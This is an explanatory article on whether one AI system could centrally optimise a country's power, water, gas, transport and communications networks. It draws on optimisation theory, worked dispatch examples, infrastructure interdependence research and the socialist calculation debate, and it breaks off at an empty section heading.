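# Could one AI system run a nation's infrastructure? Central optimisation of systems that depend on people

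## What it would mean for one system to run a nation's infrastructure

Central optimisation of infrastructure is the idea that one AI system should decide how a country's power, gas, water, transport and communications networks run, treating them as a single problem. Today different organisations run those networks, and most handle only one sector. A central system would take in measurements from all of the networks, work out what each should do next and, in the more ambitious versions, carry out the decision itself. The idea is hard to assess because drivers, households and firms change what they do when prices or timetables change, and governments change the rules, so every decision alters the conditions for the next one.

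Infrastructure here means the networks that supply those five services. Definitions vary. Hall, in *Using system-of-systems modelling and simulation to inform sustainable infrastructure choices*, adds flood protection and solid waste, and leaves out the schools, hospitals and banks that some definitions count as social infrastructure. He treats the networks as "socio-technical" because the pipes and cables are useless without the people who plan, operate and mend them. A US presidential commission, quoted in Ouyang (2014), described an infrastructure system as a network of "independent, mostly privately-owned" systems that work together. Anyone who wanted to run all of it from one place would first need powers that many separate owners now hold.

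### Optimisation and control

An optimisation problem has variables, an objective function and constraints. The variables are the quantities someone can choose, such as the output of each power plant. The objective function is a formula that scores every possible choice, for instance by its total cost, and so states what counts as better. The constraints rule out choices that physics, equipment or law does not allow. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write the general form as

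minimise f₀(x), subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and gᵢ(x) = 0,

where x is the list of variables, f₀ is the objective and the other functions are the constraints.

Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts. Plant A can supply up to 80 megawatts at £40 per megawatt-hour, and plant B can supply any amount at £90. The cheapest plan runs A at full capacity and takes 20 megawatts from B, at a cost of £5,000 an hour. One more megawatt of capacity at A would replace a megawatt from B and save £50 an hour. That £50 is the shadow price of A's capacity limit. A constraint's shadow price is how much the best achievable objective improves when the constraint loosens by one unit. Engineers use the term dispatch for deciding how much each plant produces in the next minutes or hours. Dispatch on a national grid is the same kind of problem, with far more variables and with limits on how much power each line can carry.

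Boyd and Vandenberghe write that in the normal use of optimisation, the user states what they want and an algorithm decides on the action. The user has to state the objective because the mathematics does not supply one. Boyd and Vandenberghe also warn that computers cannot, in general, solve optimisation problems exactly. The main exception is convex problems, roughly those in which the average of two workable plans is also workable and costs no more than the average of their costs. Solvers handle convex problems reliably, some of them in milliseconds. An AI system might use such solvers, learn from data to forecast the demand that goes into them, or learn to choose actions directly.

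Control keeps the results of a plan on course. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a textbook by the control theorists Karl Åström and Richard Murray, defines it as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems, centred on a cycle of sensing, computation and actuation. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the boiler on or off and measures again. This is closed-loop control, in which the controller continually measures the results of its actions and corrects them. A timer that fires the boiler at six every morning, whatever the temperature, is open-loop control. Feedback allows a controller to work from a model that is somewhat wrong, because the errors show up in the measurements. But feedback also links parts of a system that previously did not affect one another, and if badly designed it can make a stable system unstable.

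"Running" infrastructure can mean planning what to build over years and decades, or operating what already exists over seconds to days. The U.S. Department of Energy (2016) lists separate tools for these jobs: capacity expansion models for investment, production cost models for switching plants on and dispatching them, and a further group for checking the network's reliability. The plan still has to work in operation. *Improving Power System Modeling*, from the US national laboratory NREL, describes taking the plants that an expansion model builds and retires, and running them through a production cost model hour by hour to see whether the planned system would work. Helping to choose a reservoir site for 2045 is a very different job from opening the valves this afternoon, so a program's success at planning is weak evidence that it could operate the system.

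### How networks depend on one another

Two networks are coupled when the state of one depends on the state of the other, as when gas pumps need electricity and power plants need gas. The standard vocabulary comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, who distinguished four kinds of coupling:

- Physical: one network consumes what another delivers. In an example from Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, a water company's pumps need the electricity that a local substation supplies.
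- Cyber: one network needs information from another. Grid operators monitor and control their equipment over communication links, as *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) notes, and the communication network needs power in its turn.
- Geographic: two networks occupy the same place. When a bridge failed in the English town of Whitehaven, Hall reports, residents lost electricity, gas and telephone together, because the bridge carried the wires and pipes for all three.
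- Logical: any other link, usually one that runs through human decisions. Commuters who give up the subway for the bus shift load between two networks that no pipe, cable or shared site need connect.

Hall observes that network operators have tended to assume that other networks will keep working whatever happens. A flood in York showed that this assumption is unsafe when it knocked out telecommunications, which disrupted police and hospitals as far away as Newcastle. Engineers use the term "cascade" when one failure overloads or disables other components, which then fail in turn. Much of the appeal of a central system is that it could take these links between networks into account, which someone planning one network in isolation cannot do.

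The fourth kind of coupling matters most for central control and is the least developed. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complained that analysts file it under "human factors" and rarely include it in their assessments. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, still found it a residual category that means different things to different people. They object in particular that it combines self-organising behaviour, such as passengers' shifting demand for subways and buses, with designed rules, such as a city's requirements for the spacing and repair of gas and water pipes under the same road. The difference matters for a central system because rules are written down and an authority can change them, but it can only predict or influence behaviour, and it may get either wrong.

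### Systems that depend on people's choices

A system is human-coupled when its behaviour depends on people's choices and those choices respond to how the system runs. Electric cars are a clear example. *Braess' Paradoxes in Coupled Power and Transportation Systems* (2025) models drivers who each choose a route, which determines where they charge. Drivers try to keep down the combined cost of congestion delay and charging, which depends partly on the electricity price at that point in the grid. *A Coupled V2G Equilibrium Model of Electric Vehicle and Power System Interactions* (2026) adds waiting times at charging stations and cars that sell power back to the grid.

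Prices affect how people drive, which changes both the traffic and the electrical load. Traffic and load together then change the delays and prices that the next drivers face. If prices p lead to traffic flows x(p), and those flows put a load d(x) on the grid, then the next prices are P(d(x(p))). Prices stop changing only when p = P(d(x(p))), meaning that drivers' responses to the current prices lead to the same prices again.

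The prices may never settle, because drivers react to each change. In an invented example, 1,000 cars use two charging stations, each of which charges 20p per unit plus 2p for every hundred cars that use it. With 700 cars in the north and 300 in the south, the operator publishes prices of 34p and 26p. If 200 drivers then switch to the south, both prices settle at 30p. If 400 switch, the prices swap, and the next announcement may send the same 400 drivers back, filling the roads between the stations each time. The equipment and pricing formula are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how many drivers react to the 8p gap. The operator cannot measure that number in advance, and it may change once drivers learn how the prices behave. A planner who knew how drivers would react could set prices accordingly, and *Optimal Pricing of Electric Vehicle Charging on Coupled Power-Transportation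 Network* (2025) belongs to a line of research on that problem. Hall estimates that electric vehicles could take more than 15% of British electricity generation in 2050, which would make charging a substantial part of national demand.

The same thing also happens slowly. ITRC's *Infrastructure as a complex adaptive system*, from a consortium of British universities, points out that infrastructure hardly seems to change from day to day but over decades reshapes where people settle and how an economy works. The consortium's national planning model, NISMOD, leaves out most of this feedback. Hall explains that the feedback is hard to quantify and that the team did not yet think the added complexity of modelling it was warranted, so they test different assumptions about growth instead. That is a sensible choice in a tool that informs human planners, but the gap would be more worrying in a system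 that acted on its own results.

### One computation, one objective, one authority

"A single system" can mean that one computation works out the decisions for every network, that one objective function scores all those decisions, or that one authority has the power to carry them out. Any one of these can exist without the other two.

*Multi-system intervention optimization for interdependent infrastructure* (2022) applies one computation to networks under several authorities. It optimises works on roads, railways and water pipes together, while each operator remains responsible for the costs of the work and of lost service on its own network. When NISMOD simulates a given plan, it runs one computation but has no single objective. It reports spare capacity, service delivered, cost and greenhouse gas emissions separately, and people have to weigh them.

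A government could do the reverse and require every network company to minimise the same national formula, such as total cost plus a fixed charge per tonne of carbon, while each company controlled its own equipment and did its own calculations. There would then be one objective but many computations and authorities. A state that owns the railways, the grid and the waterworks has a single authority over all three. But if it runs them through separate ministries with separate planners and targets, as Hall says governments traditionally have, it has neither a common computation nor a common objective.

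From here on, "central optimiser" means one system that computes decisions for all the networks under one objective function. This definition combines the first two senses and leaves the third open. How much authority to give the system is a separate choice, and that authority can be partial.

### Five levels of central control

The five levels below are a home-made scale for this discussion and come from no published standard.

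1. Advice. The system recommends and people decide. NISMOD simulates the results of investment plans decades ahead, and contributed to Britain's National Infrastructure Assessment in this way.
2. Schedules that a human approves. A program works out which power plants should run tomorrow, and an engineer signs the schedule off before it takes effect. The engineer is then "in the loop".
3. Automatic control of one sector. A controller adjusts generators every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance, and nobody approves the individual steps. A person who only watches and can intervene is "on the loop".
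4. Automatic control across sectors. A power line nears its limit, and one system slows car charging, delays pumping at the waterworks and reroutes traffic within the same minute.
5. Setting goals and directing people's conduct. The system itself decides how much risk of a blackout is worth a lower bill, and tells households when they may charge a car or travel.

The World Economic Forum's *Intelligent Infrastructure* (2026) sets out a vision close to level 4, in which AI is a "governing orchestration layer" that coordinates behaviour across sectors and acts "semi-autonomously" inside guardrails. Engineers would call those guardrails an operating envelope, the set of states and actions within which a controller may act. It is an advocacy paper for policy-makers and business leaders, and it maintains that the technology is ready but that governance, trust, finance and skills are missing. Some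 of its main examples are much lower on the scale. Command centres in 100 Indian cities pool data on traffic, public safety and utilities so that officials can decide faster, and France's 37.6 million smart meters are mainly used for measurement.

The boundary between the top two levels is blurred, because a system that sets charging prices to influence drivers is already steering their behaviour mildly. Level 5 begins where the system is also allowed to choose the goals, or to give orders instead of incentives. Each higher level needs a stronger safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and setting.

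### Three positions

On the first view, running a nation's networks is a very large optimisation problem that has gone unsolved for lack of data, good models and computing power. As these improve, one system with data from every network should do better than separate operators who ignore their effects on one another.

According to the second, much of the knowledge such a system would need is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, and some of it does not exist until they face a real choice. More computing power does not help if the system never receives the relevant facts.

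The third comes from control engineering. Its advocates want fast local controllers to handle changes that happen within seconds, while slower layers above them coordinate by setting targets and limits. Central optimisation can be used in the upper layers, provided that the networks keep working when it fails or makes an error.

None of the three positions, as stated here, rules out level 1, and their disagreement becomes sharp at level 4. The first two disagree about whether data can ever capture what people know and want, and whether a model of people's behaviour stays accurate once they start responding to decisions based on it. The first and third disagree about how failures spread through a centrally run network and whether a human operator adds safety or only delay. All three have to account for what computers already decide in national networks and for the record of governments that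 tried to plan by computer. Level 5 adds a dispute about who has the right to choose the objective, which a better solver would not settle.

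## The case that enough computing power makes it possible

Most of the arguments for central optimisation come from a dispute among economists over whether a state could plan a whole economy by calculation. Planning an economy is harder than running infrastructure because an economy has millions of products and keeps adding new ones, whereas a power grid or a water system has a known list of equipment and delivers much the same thing every day. A method that could plan an economy should therefore be able to run five networks. It might still be possible to run the networks centrally even if planning an economy were proved impossible.

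### Kantorovich's linear programmes

In the 1930s the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich took up a practical problem from industry. Factories can often make the same goods in several ways, and someone has to decide how much to make by each. His method, linear programming, handles problems in which everything is proportional, so that twice the output needs twice the inputs. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, writes the planner's problem as

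maximise v·y, subject to Cy ≤ x.

Here y lists the outputs to choose, v gives the value of a unit of each, and x lists the resources available. The table C shows how much of each resource a unit of each output uses.

For a whole economy, choosing v is already difficult, because somebody has to decide how many nappies a towel is worth. Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions in advance and maximising the number of complete sets. A grid operator has an easier problem, at least within one network, because customers set the demand and the operator only has to meet it cheaply.

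Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts. A remote plant produces at £20 per megawatt-hour and a local plant at £50, but the line from the remote plant carries at most 100 megawatts. If r and l are the outputs of the remote and local plants, the problem is

minimise 20r + 50l, subject to r + l = 150, 0 ≤ r ≤ 100, l ≥ 0.

Every megawatt that comes from the remote plant instead of the local one saves £30 an hour, so the cheapest plan uses the line's full capacity, with r = 100 and l = 50. It costs 100 × £20 + 50 × £50 = £4,500 an hour. With no limit on the line, the remote plant would supply everything for £3,000 an hour. One more megawatt of line capacity would save another £30 an hour, which is the line's shadow price. The shadow price stays at £30 until the line can carry the town's whole demand, then drops to zero because further capacity would go unused.

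Electricity now has a different price in each place. An extra megawatt costs £50 an hour to supply in the town and £20 beside the remote plant, and the £30 difference is the line's shadow price. These prices also provide a check on the plan. The town's demand is worth £7,500 an hour at £50, and the line's capacity is worth £3,000 at £30. Subtracting the second from the first gives £4,500, exactly what the plan costs. The same calculation with any admissible set of prices gives a figure that no plan can cost less than. The gap between that figure and a plan's cost is therefore the most that a better plan could save, and a gap of zero means the plan is the best possible. Large-scale solvers use this gap to decide when to stop.

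The same method works for networks other than electricity. The pumps at a waterworks add a term to the power balance, and a gas-fired plant adds a term to the gas balance, so one linear programme can hold all five networks and the couplings between them. A cap on pollution is one more constraint. The solution sets every output and values every bottleneck in the same units, whichever network it is in. Separate operators have no such common measure, which is a large part of why a central optimiser is attractive.

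### From trial and error to the computer

Early in the twentieth century, the economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone showed that a set of simultaneous equations could describe efficient prices in a socialist economy. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s with a trial-and-error procedure. Planners would start from any set of prices, raise the price of whatever was in shortage, lower the price of whatever was in surplus, and repeat.

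In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange thought that this answer had become old-fashioned. He wrote that a computer would solve the equations "in less than a second", and that the market was a computing device from the age before electronics. He had good reason to prefer the computer, because people trade at the wrong prices while a market moves towards the right one. Some of them lose money, and prices may swing back and forth without settling. A computer can find the right price before anyone acts. The drivers who shuttled between two charging stations in the earlier example were part of a market's search for a price. A computer given the number who would respond could have found the 30p price without sending anyone across town.

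Lange's argument about investment applies even more directly to infrastructure. Current prices reflect existing equipment, which an investment changes. In the two-plant example, the line's shadow price is £30, but 50 megawatts of new capacity would reduce it to zero, so the current price is not enough to show whether another line is worth building. A planner needs the prices that would hold after construction, which are not yet available from any market, and Lange proposed calculating them by mathematical programming. He granted that some problems were too complex for any computer or too expensive to compute, and he left consumer goods to the market, where sales would have to confirm the computer's forecasts.

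A generation later, the economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott revived the case. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993), they argued that detailed planning, with costs counted in hours of labour, was feasible on the computers then available in the West if programmers chose efficient algorithms.

Cottrell and Cockshott, with Michaelson, later made what is probably the best argument on this side in *Is Economic Planning Hypercomputational?* It treats people trading in a market as a distributed computer, and argues that a general-purpose computer can work out anything they can. If the perfect allocation is out of the planner's reach, it is also out of the market's, because the number of people available to calculate grows in proportion to the economy, while in the hardest cases the calculation grows exponentially. Planners therefore need only match the arrangement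 they would replace, which is a much lower standard than perfection. For infrastructure, that arrangement is a set of separate control rooms that mostly do not coordinate. The argument assumes that the computer starts with everything the people in the market know, which Hayek's followers deny.

In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Spyridon Samothrakis (2020) tested how quickly a computer could plan an economy "in natura", meaning in physical quantities, without money. He generated imaginary economies with up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods, each of which needed between 500 and 2,000 other goods to produce. A desktop processor solved every case in under 20 seconds. He proposes rerunning the plan every night with new reports from factories and citizens, and using it to supply basic goods alongside a market. He assumes that everyone involved has an interest in cooperating.

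In those 20 seconds, the processor solved the equation (I − A)x = d. The list d gives the final goods that people are to receive, and the table A gives the amount of each good that goes into making every other. Solving for x gives the total that each industry must produce, but involves no choice between plans. Shalizi made this objection to an earlier paper of Cockshott's, arguing that the equation takes as given what to produce and a single way of producing it, so that only adding up remains. (He allows that some of Cockshott's later papers do state the optimisation problem.) In the two-plant example, someone would first have to settle on 100 and 50 megawatts, and the equation would then give the fuel required. Samothrakis's result is good evidence that a computer can keep a very large plan consistent, but it gives little idea of how long it would take to find the best plan.

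### A thousand years for one plan

Shalizi had estimated exactly that in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the essay that began the exchange. The fastest general algorithms he knew of for linear programmes were interior-point methods, which approach the optimum through the interior of the set of workable plans. With n variables, m constraints and a tolerated error ε, the best guarantee on their arithmetic was a number of steps proportional to

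(m + n)^(3/2) · n² · log(1/ε).

If constraints and variables grow together, the solving time rises as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

In 2012, good commercial software could handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop machine, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983 at 12 million, but a plan must list each product separately for each place, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With only 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion variables. Solving time grows much faster than the number of variables, so calculating one plan would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

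He also considered the obvious ways to reduce the computation. Accepting a rougher answer saves little, because the amount of computation depends only on the logarithm of the error. Calculating the prices alone, and leaving firms to respond to them, is as hard as calculating the plan. Splitting the problem into independent parts would help enormously, but an economy cannot be split this way, if only because every industry draws on the same supply of labour.

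The weak point of such estimates is the exponent, which is an upper limit for one family of algorithms applied to any linear programme. *Critique of Engelhardt on planning* (Cottrell, 2021) shows how far the estimates can fall. The economist Lucas Engelhardt had calculated that dividing 80,000 goods among six billion consumers would take 10^19 years on the 500 fastest supercomputers of 2013, assuming a general method whose work grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. Cottrell instead moved each good, step by step, from people who valued an extra unit less to people who valued it more. His running time grew only in proportion to the size of the problem, and 100 million unknowns took about a minute on one core of a desktop PC. He extrapolated that Engelhardt's full case would take about five minutes on a supercomputer.

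Cottrell succeeded in good part because the problem was easy, since the allocation of one good has no effect on the value of any other. He also calls it absurd to suppose that planners could know every consumer's preferences. Still, a change of algorithm can cut the estimated computing time from 10^19 years to five minutes, so the original estimate was not strong evidence that the task is impossible.

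### Solvers that only multiply and add

Linear programmes that do not come apart need a more general improvement, and over the past few years first-order methods have provided one. Interior-point methods have to solve a large system of equations at every step. To do so they factorise a matrix, which means rewriting the table of coefficients as a product of simpler tables. That takes a great deal of memory and is hard to divide among processors. A first-order method called primal–dual hybrid gradient, or PDHG, avoids it. In slightly simplified form, it handles the two-plant example like this:

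1. Start with a guess at the outputs and the price, say 90 megawatts from the remote plant, 40 from the local one and £45 in the town.
2. Compare each plant's cost with the price. The remote plant is £25 cheaper, so raise its output until it reaches the line's limit of 100. The local plant is £5 dearer, so trim its output to, say, 35.
3. Add up the supply. It comes to 135 megawatts against a demand of 150, so raise the price.
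4. Repeat until the outputs and the price stop moving, which happens at 100 megawatts, 50 megawatts and £50.

In a large problem, step 2 multiplies the table of coefficients by the list of prices, and step 3 multiplies the same table by the list of outputs. Each is a matrix-vector product, which means multiplying every entry in the table by the matching number in the list and then adding up the results. Most entries are zero and need no work. Graphics processors (GPUs) are good at handling the rest because they can spread the work across thousands of cores at once. The full method calculates the shortage in step 3 from outputs projected a little ahead, which damps the swings. Otherwise it is very close to Lange's trial and error, but run inside a computer, where a wrong price harms nobody.

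In September, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) took this approach further in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*. Their solver, SHARDLP, splits the table and the solution across many GPUs, so no single machine has to hold all of either while solving. They ran it on eleven large test problems that Google had released, then on larger ones.

| Problem | Variables | GPUs | Solver time | Result |
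|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour of 100 million stars (lower bound) | 1.185 billion | 8 H200 | 593 seconds | Accepted, with a gap of up to 1% |
| World shipping routes (simplified) | 229 million | 2 H200 | 1,921 seconds | Accepted, with a gap of up to 1% |
| Heat Source Easy | 32 million | 8 of an older type | 8 hours | Accepted under a different test |
| Heat Source Hard | 32 million | – | – | Not solved |
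| Synthetic goods deliveries | 13.6 billion | 76 of mixed types | 1,905 seconds | Accepted under a stricter test on the gap |

The star problem took 933 seconds from loading the prepared data to writing out the answer, excluding data preparation. An earlier solver needed 21 hours on a conventional 32-core machine. Shalizi's rule, even with his generous assumption that 12 million variables take one second, implies about 110 days for a problem of this size. The hardware and accuracy differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large enough to matter even in a loose comparison.

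SHARDLP satisfied the constraints of the star problem very precisely, but the test allowed a gap of up to 1% between the cost of the answer and the proven minimum. On a system that costs £10 billion a year to run, 1% is £100 million a year. Greater precision takes more rounds. Shalizi's formula, in which extra accuracy takes little additional computation, applies to interior-point methods. *Hybridizing PDHG and Interior-Point Methods* (2026), whose tests use the commercial solver Gurobi, describes the available methods as offering different trade-offs between running time and accuracy.

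A problem's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. In the two heat-source problems, the solver must locate hidden sources of heat from temperature readings and the equations of heat flow. These problems have 37 times fewer variables than the star problem, yet the easier one took 935,040 rounds of calculation, while the deliveries problem, with 13.6 billion variables, took 4,600. SHARDLP did not solve the harder heat-source problem. Flows through pipes and wires also obey physical equations that tie each point to its neighbours, so the heat-source problems may be the better guide to how such a solver would perform on a national network.

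The largest result is less impressive than it looks. The deliveries problem moves 34 commodities from factories through warehouses to shops, and its constraints divide exactly into 34 sets of 60,005, so apparently no constraint joins one commodity to another. If so, it is 34 separate problems of 400 million variables each, and Shalizi said an economy can't be divided like this. Infrastructure can't either, and a central optimiser would have little purpose if the networks could be solved one at a time. Adding processors does not always help either. On a shipping problem for the Mediterranean, 4,000 rounds took 107 seconds on one GPU and 113 seconds on four, because exchanging results between the GPUs used up the time saved.

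In a hypothetical country with 30 million homes, the system might schedule one appliance per home in half-hour steps. A day's plan would then have 30 million × 48 = 1.44 billion variables, slightly more than the star problem. A solution that takes a quarter of an hour is fast enough for tomorrow's schedule but too slow for a controller that must act within a minute. On size alone, the optimists now have the stronger argument for infrastructure, at least where a linear model is good enough.

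Shalizi would not necessarily object. He wrote in 2012 that planning is entirely possible with good data, a clear objective and a limited enough scope, and that the scope would widen as computers improved. He still maintains in his notebook *Planned Economies* (2021, last updated April 2025) that difficulty grows faster than size. But he distinguishes planning an economy from planning roads, dams and power grids, and considers the latter unavoidable and therefore evidently possible. That kind of planning means deciding what to build, which is a good deal less than operating it automatically.

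### Where a faster solver does not help

Many decisions in infrastructure are all or nothing. Suppose the local plant in the example cannot run below 80 megawatts. The town still needs it, because the line carries only 100, so the best plan becomes 80 megawatts from the local plant and 70 from the remote one, at £5,400 an hour. The line is no longer full, so one more megawatt of capacity would save nothing and the shadow price is zero. But 50 more megawatts would let the operator switch off the local plant and save £2,400 an hour, a saving that a planner who relied on the shadow price would miss.

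The problem is no longer convex, because the average of "off" and "80 megawatts" is 40 megawatts, which the plant cannot produce. Fifty plants that can each be on or off give about a thousand trillion combinations for a single hour. Good software rules out most of them without examining them, and Cottrell and colleagues point out that such problems are often easy in practice and hard only within certain ranges. But a quick answer is not guaranteed. Shalizi adds that the same fixed costs undermine the theorems about efficient markets.

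SHARDLP's main result avoids this difficulty. A traveller either goes directly from one star to another or does not, but the linear programme allows half a journey. Its solution therefore gives a minimum length for any tour, but not a route that anyone could follow. The shipping problems also leave out the whole-number decisions in the original problems.

Physics can make a problem non-convex too. In a gas pipe, the square of the flow is proportional to the difference between the squares of the pressures at its two ends. In convenient units, pressures of 5 and 4 give a flow of 3, and pressures of 5 and 5 give no flow. The average of those two states has pressures of 5 and 4.5 and a flow of 1.5, but a real pipe at those pressures would carry about 2.2. Alternating current raises similar difficulties. Engineers often substitute straight-line approximations, and Lange reported that these suffice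 for a very large number of problems. Someone still has to check the resulting plan against the full equations before relying on it, because it may break a real limit even if it satisfies all the approximations.

Uncertainty makes the problem larger. If the invented country plans tomorrow against 100 possible weather forecasts, with a separate schedule for each, its 1.44 billion variables become 144 billion, about ten times the largest problem that SHARDLP solved. If the plan must also allow for new decisions during the day, and each hour can turn out in just two ways, there are nearly 17 million possible days. Planning for only the most likely day takes much less computation, but it can miss a weakness in the plan. Samothrakis simulated a fictional village that divided its output between consumption and investment. When he made part of its stocks vanish at random, the village collapsed under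 the plans with low investment and never recovered. He notes that a model without randomness would not have revealed the danger.

False inputs are worse, since nothing in the calculation reveals them. Suppose the engineer responsible for the line reports a limit of 80 megawatts, to be on the safe side, when it could carry 100. The best plan under that limit takes 80 from the remote plant and 70 from the local one, and costs £5,100 an hour, £600 more than necessary. The plan still passes the shadow-price check for optimality. There are methods for handling honest errors, which tend to cancel out, but Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for people lying to planners about what they have and what they can do, as Soviet managers did. Meters make some lies harder on a modern grid, but planners still rely largely on owners to report a plant's running costs or how much power a factory could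 do without this evening.

Penalties might discourage people from exaggerating their needs. In his June 2026 preprint *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Ricardo Fernández Salguero simulated 1,500 reports of need and compared honest ones with exaggerated ones. His audit rule caught 91% of the exaggerations, and lying reduced the average payoff. He draws only cautious conclusions because he tested a deliberately severe penalty against one pattern of lying, with everyone lying at once.

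### A simulated contest between a planner and a market

The same preprint directly compares a computer planner with simulated markets. Each of its artificial economies has 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner receives noisy reports of demand, calculates the output every sector needs and prioritises essential goods. In the market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. A third arrangement, which Fernández Salguero calls a meta-market, smooths prices more strongly and holds larger reserves. A scoring program combines eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, into a single loss.

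The planner's mean loss was 0.1018, compared with 0.2679 for the meta-market, the better of the two market variants, and 0.3072 for the ordinary market. The planner beat both markets in all ten initial economies and in five others held back for testing, under all 25 sets of scoring weights. A program that searched for shocks severe enough to reverse the ranking found none.

Fernández Salguero nevertheless denies that this shows planning is superior, and his reasons are convincing. In a typical simulated economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, because the program assigns firms to sectors at random and firms cannot enter an empty sector. Only the planner uses the table of what each industry needs from the others, while the market's firms produce without buying inputs. The program also fixes the planner's violations of rights at zero, so no shock could reveal one. The planner also won in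 all 100 further economies he ran, but he points out that more economies generated the same way cannot correct a bias they all share.

In a simulated fuel and transport crisis, the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet, while the ordinary market left 78% unmet. The planner had a rule that raised essential supplies towards 94% of demand wherever capacity allowed, and the market had no equivalent. Fernández Salguero therefore attributes the difference to this rule, which a decentralised system could also adopt through public reserves or rationing. He proposes a new comparison in which both systems have the same production table, both must pay and wait for new capacity, and rights violations depend on what each system does.

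## The case that the necessary knowledge cannot be centralised

A solver needs numbers before it can calculate anything. In the two-plant example, someone had to supply the £20 and the £50, the limit on the line and the town's demand. Economists who reject central planning mostly argue about this step. They doubt that a planner could obtain the numbers, and some doubt that the numbers would exist at all without a market. If they are right, a faster solver would not make the plan any better.

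### Mises on prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the dispute with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), an attack on the idea that a state could own every mine and factory and still run them rationally. One of his examples is a new railway, and the argument runs like this:

1. A railway takes labour, iron, coal and machinery to build, and makes transport cheaper afterwards. Whoever decides whether to build it has to weigh the costs against the savings.
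2. Nobody can subtract tonnes of iron from hours of labour, so the comparison needs a common unit.
3. That unit has to reflect what each input could achieve elsewhere. Market prices do this, because everyone with a use for iron bids for it.
4. A state that owns all the iron never buys or sells any, so iron has no price.
5. The planner therefore cannot tell whether the railway is worthwhile, either before building it or afterwards.

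Mises allowed his planner a good deal. People could still trade consumer goods for money, and the planner could know exactly which goods they wanted most. It would still lack values for the things that go into making other things. A text on Econlib, an online economics library, applies the same reasoning to a city's water. The city can bring water through an aqueduct, purify what is nearby or, in principle, synthesise it in a factory, and only a calculation in money rules out the factory. (Almost any way of counting would rule out the factory. The aqueduct and the purification plant are a better test, since one mainly needs land and concrete and the other chemicals and electricity.)

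Shadow prices answer part of this, since a linear programme can value every bottleneck in one unit without any trading. Mises conceded that a planner might value an input by working out which needs would go unmet without it, but denied that the planner could turn the result into a money price. Linear programming does this when its objective is in money. But the line's £30 shadow price came from the two plants' running costs, which depend on the market prices of fuel, labour and spare parts. Without those markets, the planner would have to supply its own figures, and any errors in them would carry over into the shadow prices.

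### Hayek on local facts

Hayek's objection in the 1930s, that nobody could solve thousands of equations, was about computing, and faster machines have weakened it. In his better-known argument, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he denied that any one mind ever has all the relevant information. He accepted that if one did, finding the best plan would be purely a problem of logic, and that such a mind would need a numerical value, or shadow price, for each scarce resource.

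The facts Hayek had in mind are small and local: a machine standing idle, a ship about to sail half empty, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. They also change all the time. On his account, goods keep arriving because people rearrange things every day and one supplier steps in when another fails. Such facts are hard to report to the centre because statistics lump together items that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to decide.

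That person knows little about the rest of the economy, and prices supply the missing information. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer somewhere in the world because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Its price rises, so users economise and switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Hardly any of these people need to know why tin became scarce.

Later writers added that some knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot put it into words. A fitter who can hear that a pump is about to fail has this kind of knowledge. The 1945 essay does not use the word, and its main examples are things people could report if asked in time. The distinction matters for AI because a sensor may easily detect an idle machine, but may not easily detect the signs of failure that a fitter hears.

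Neither argument depends on computers being slow, though both men mentioned the limits of a single mind, which has made it easy to think otherwise. The economist Duncan Foley reads Mises as claiming that no planner could work out market-clearing prices for millions of goods, and finds it ironic that Alan Turing and others were soon laying the groundwork for machines that could. Boettke, Candela and Truitt reject that reading in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*. They read Mises as saying that the planner lacks meaningful prices to put into the calculation, so even a machine that solved any linear programme instantly would not supply them.

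### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Boettke and Candela (2023) argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that a planner could not overcome Hayek's objection even by collecting everything that people know, because competition is a process of discovery that better computation cannot replace. Firms find out which of many technically possible projects are worth doing by trying them and making a profit or a loss. Until they try, this knowledge does not exist, so a planner cannot collect it.

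The owner of a cold store may not know how much electricity she could do without at six this evening. An offer of £500 to use less would give her a reason to find out. She might find that she could chill the building further in the afternoon and then switch off for an hour, which she had never considered at the usual tariff. A system that had copied all her records the night before would have missed this, because she had not yet worked it out.

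However, the example supports both sides. A central optimiser could make the £500 offer itself, and so prompt the discovery without a full market. Reproducing a rival firm that builds a better kind of cold store with its own money, after everyone else has rejected the idea, would be much harder. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, defend planning on broader grounds. They accept that Mises and Hayek's followers have a distinct view of the market process, but they do not accept that this view makes technical progress irrelevant to whether planning can work.

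### One headquarters and two managers

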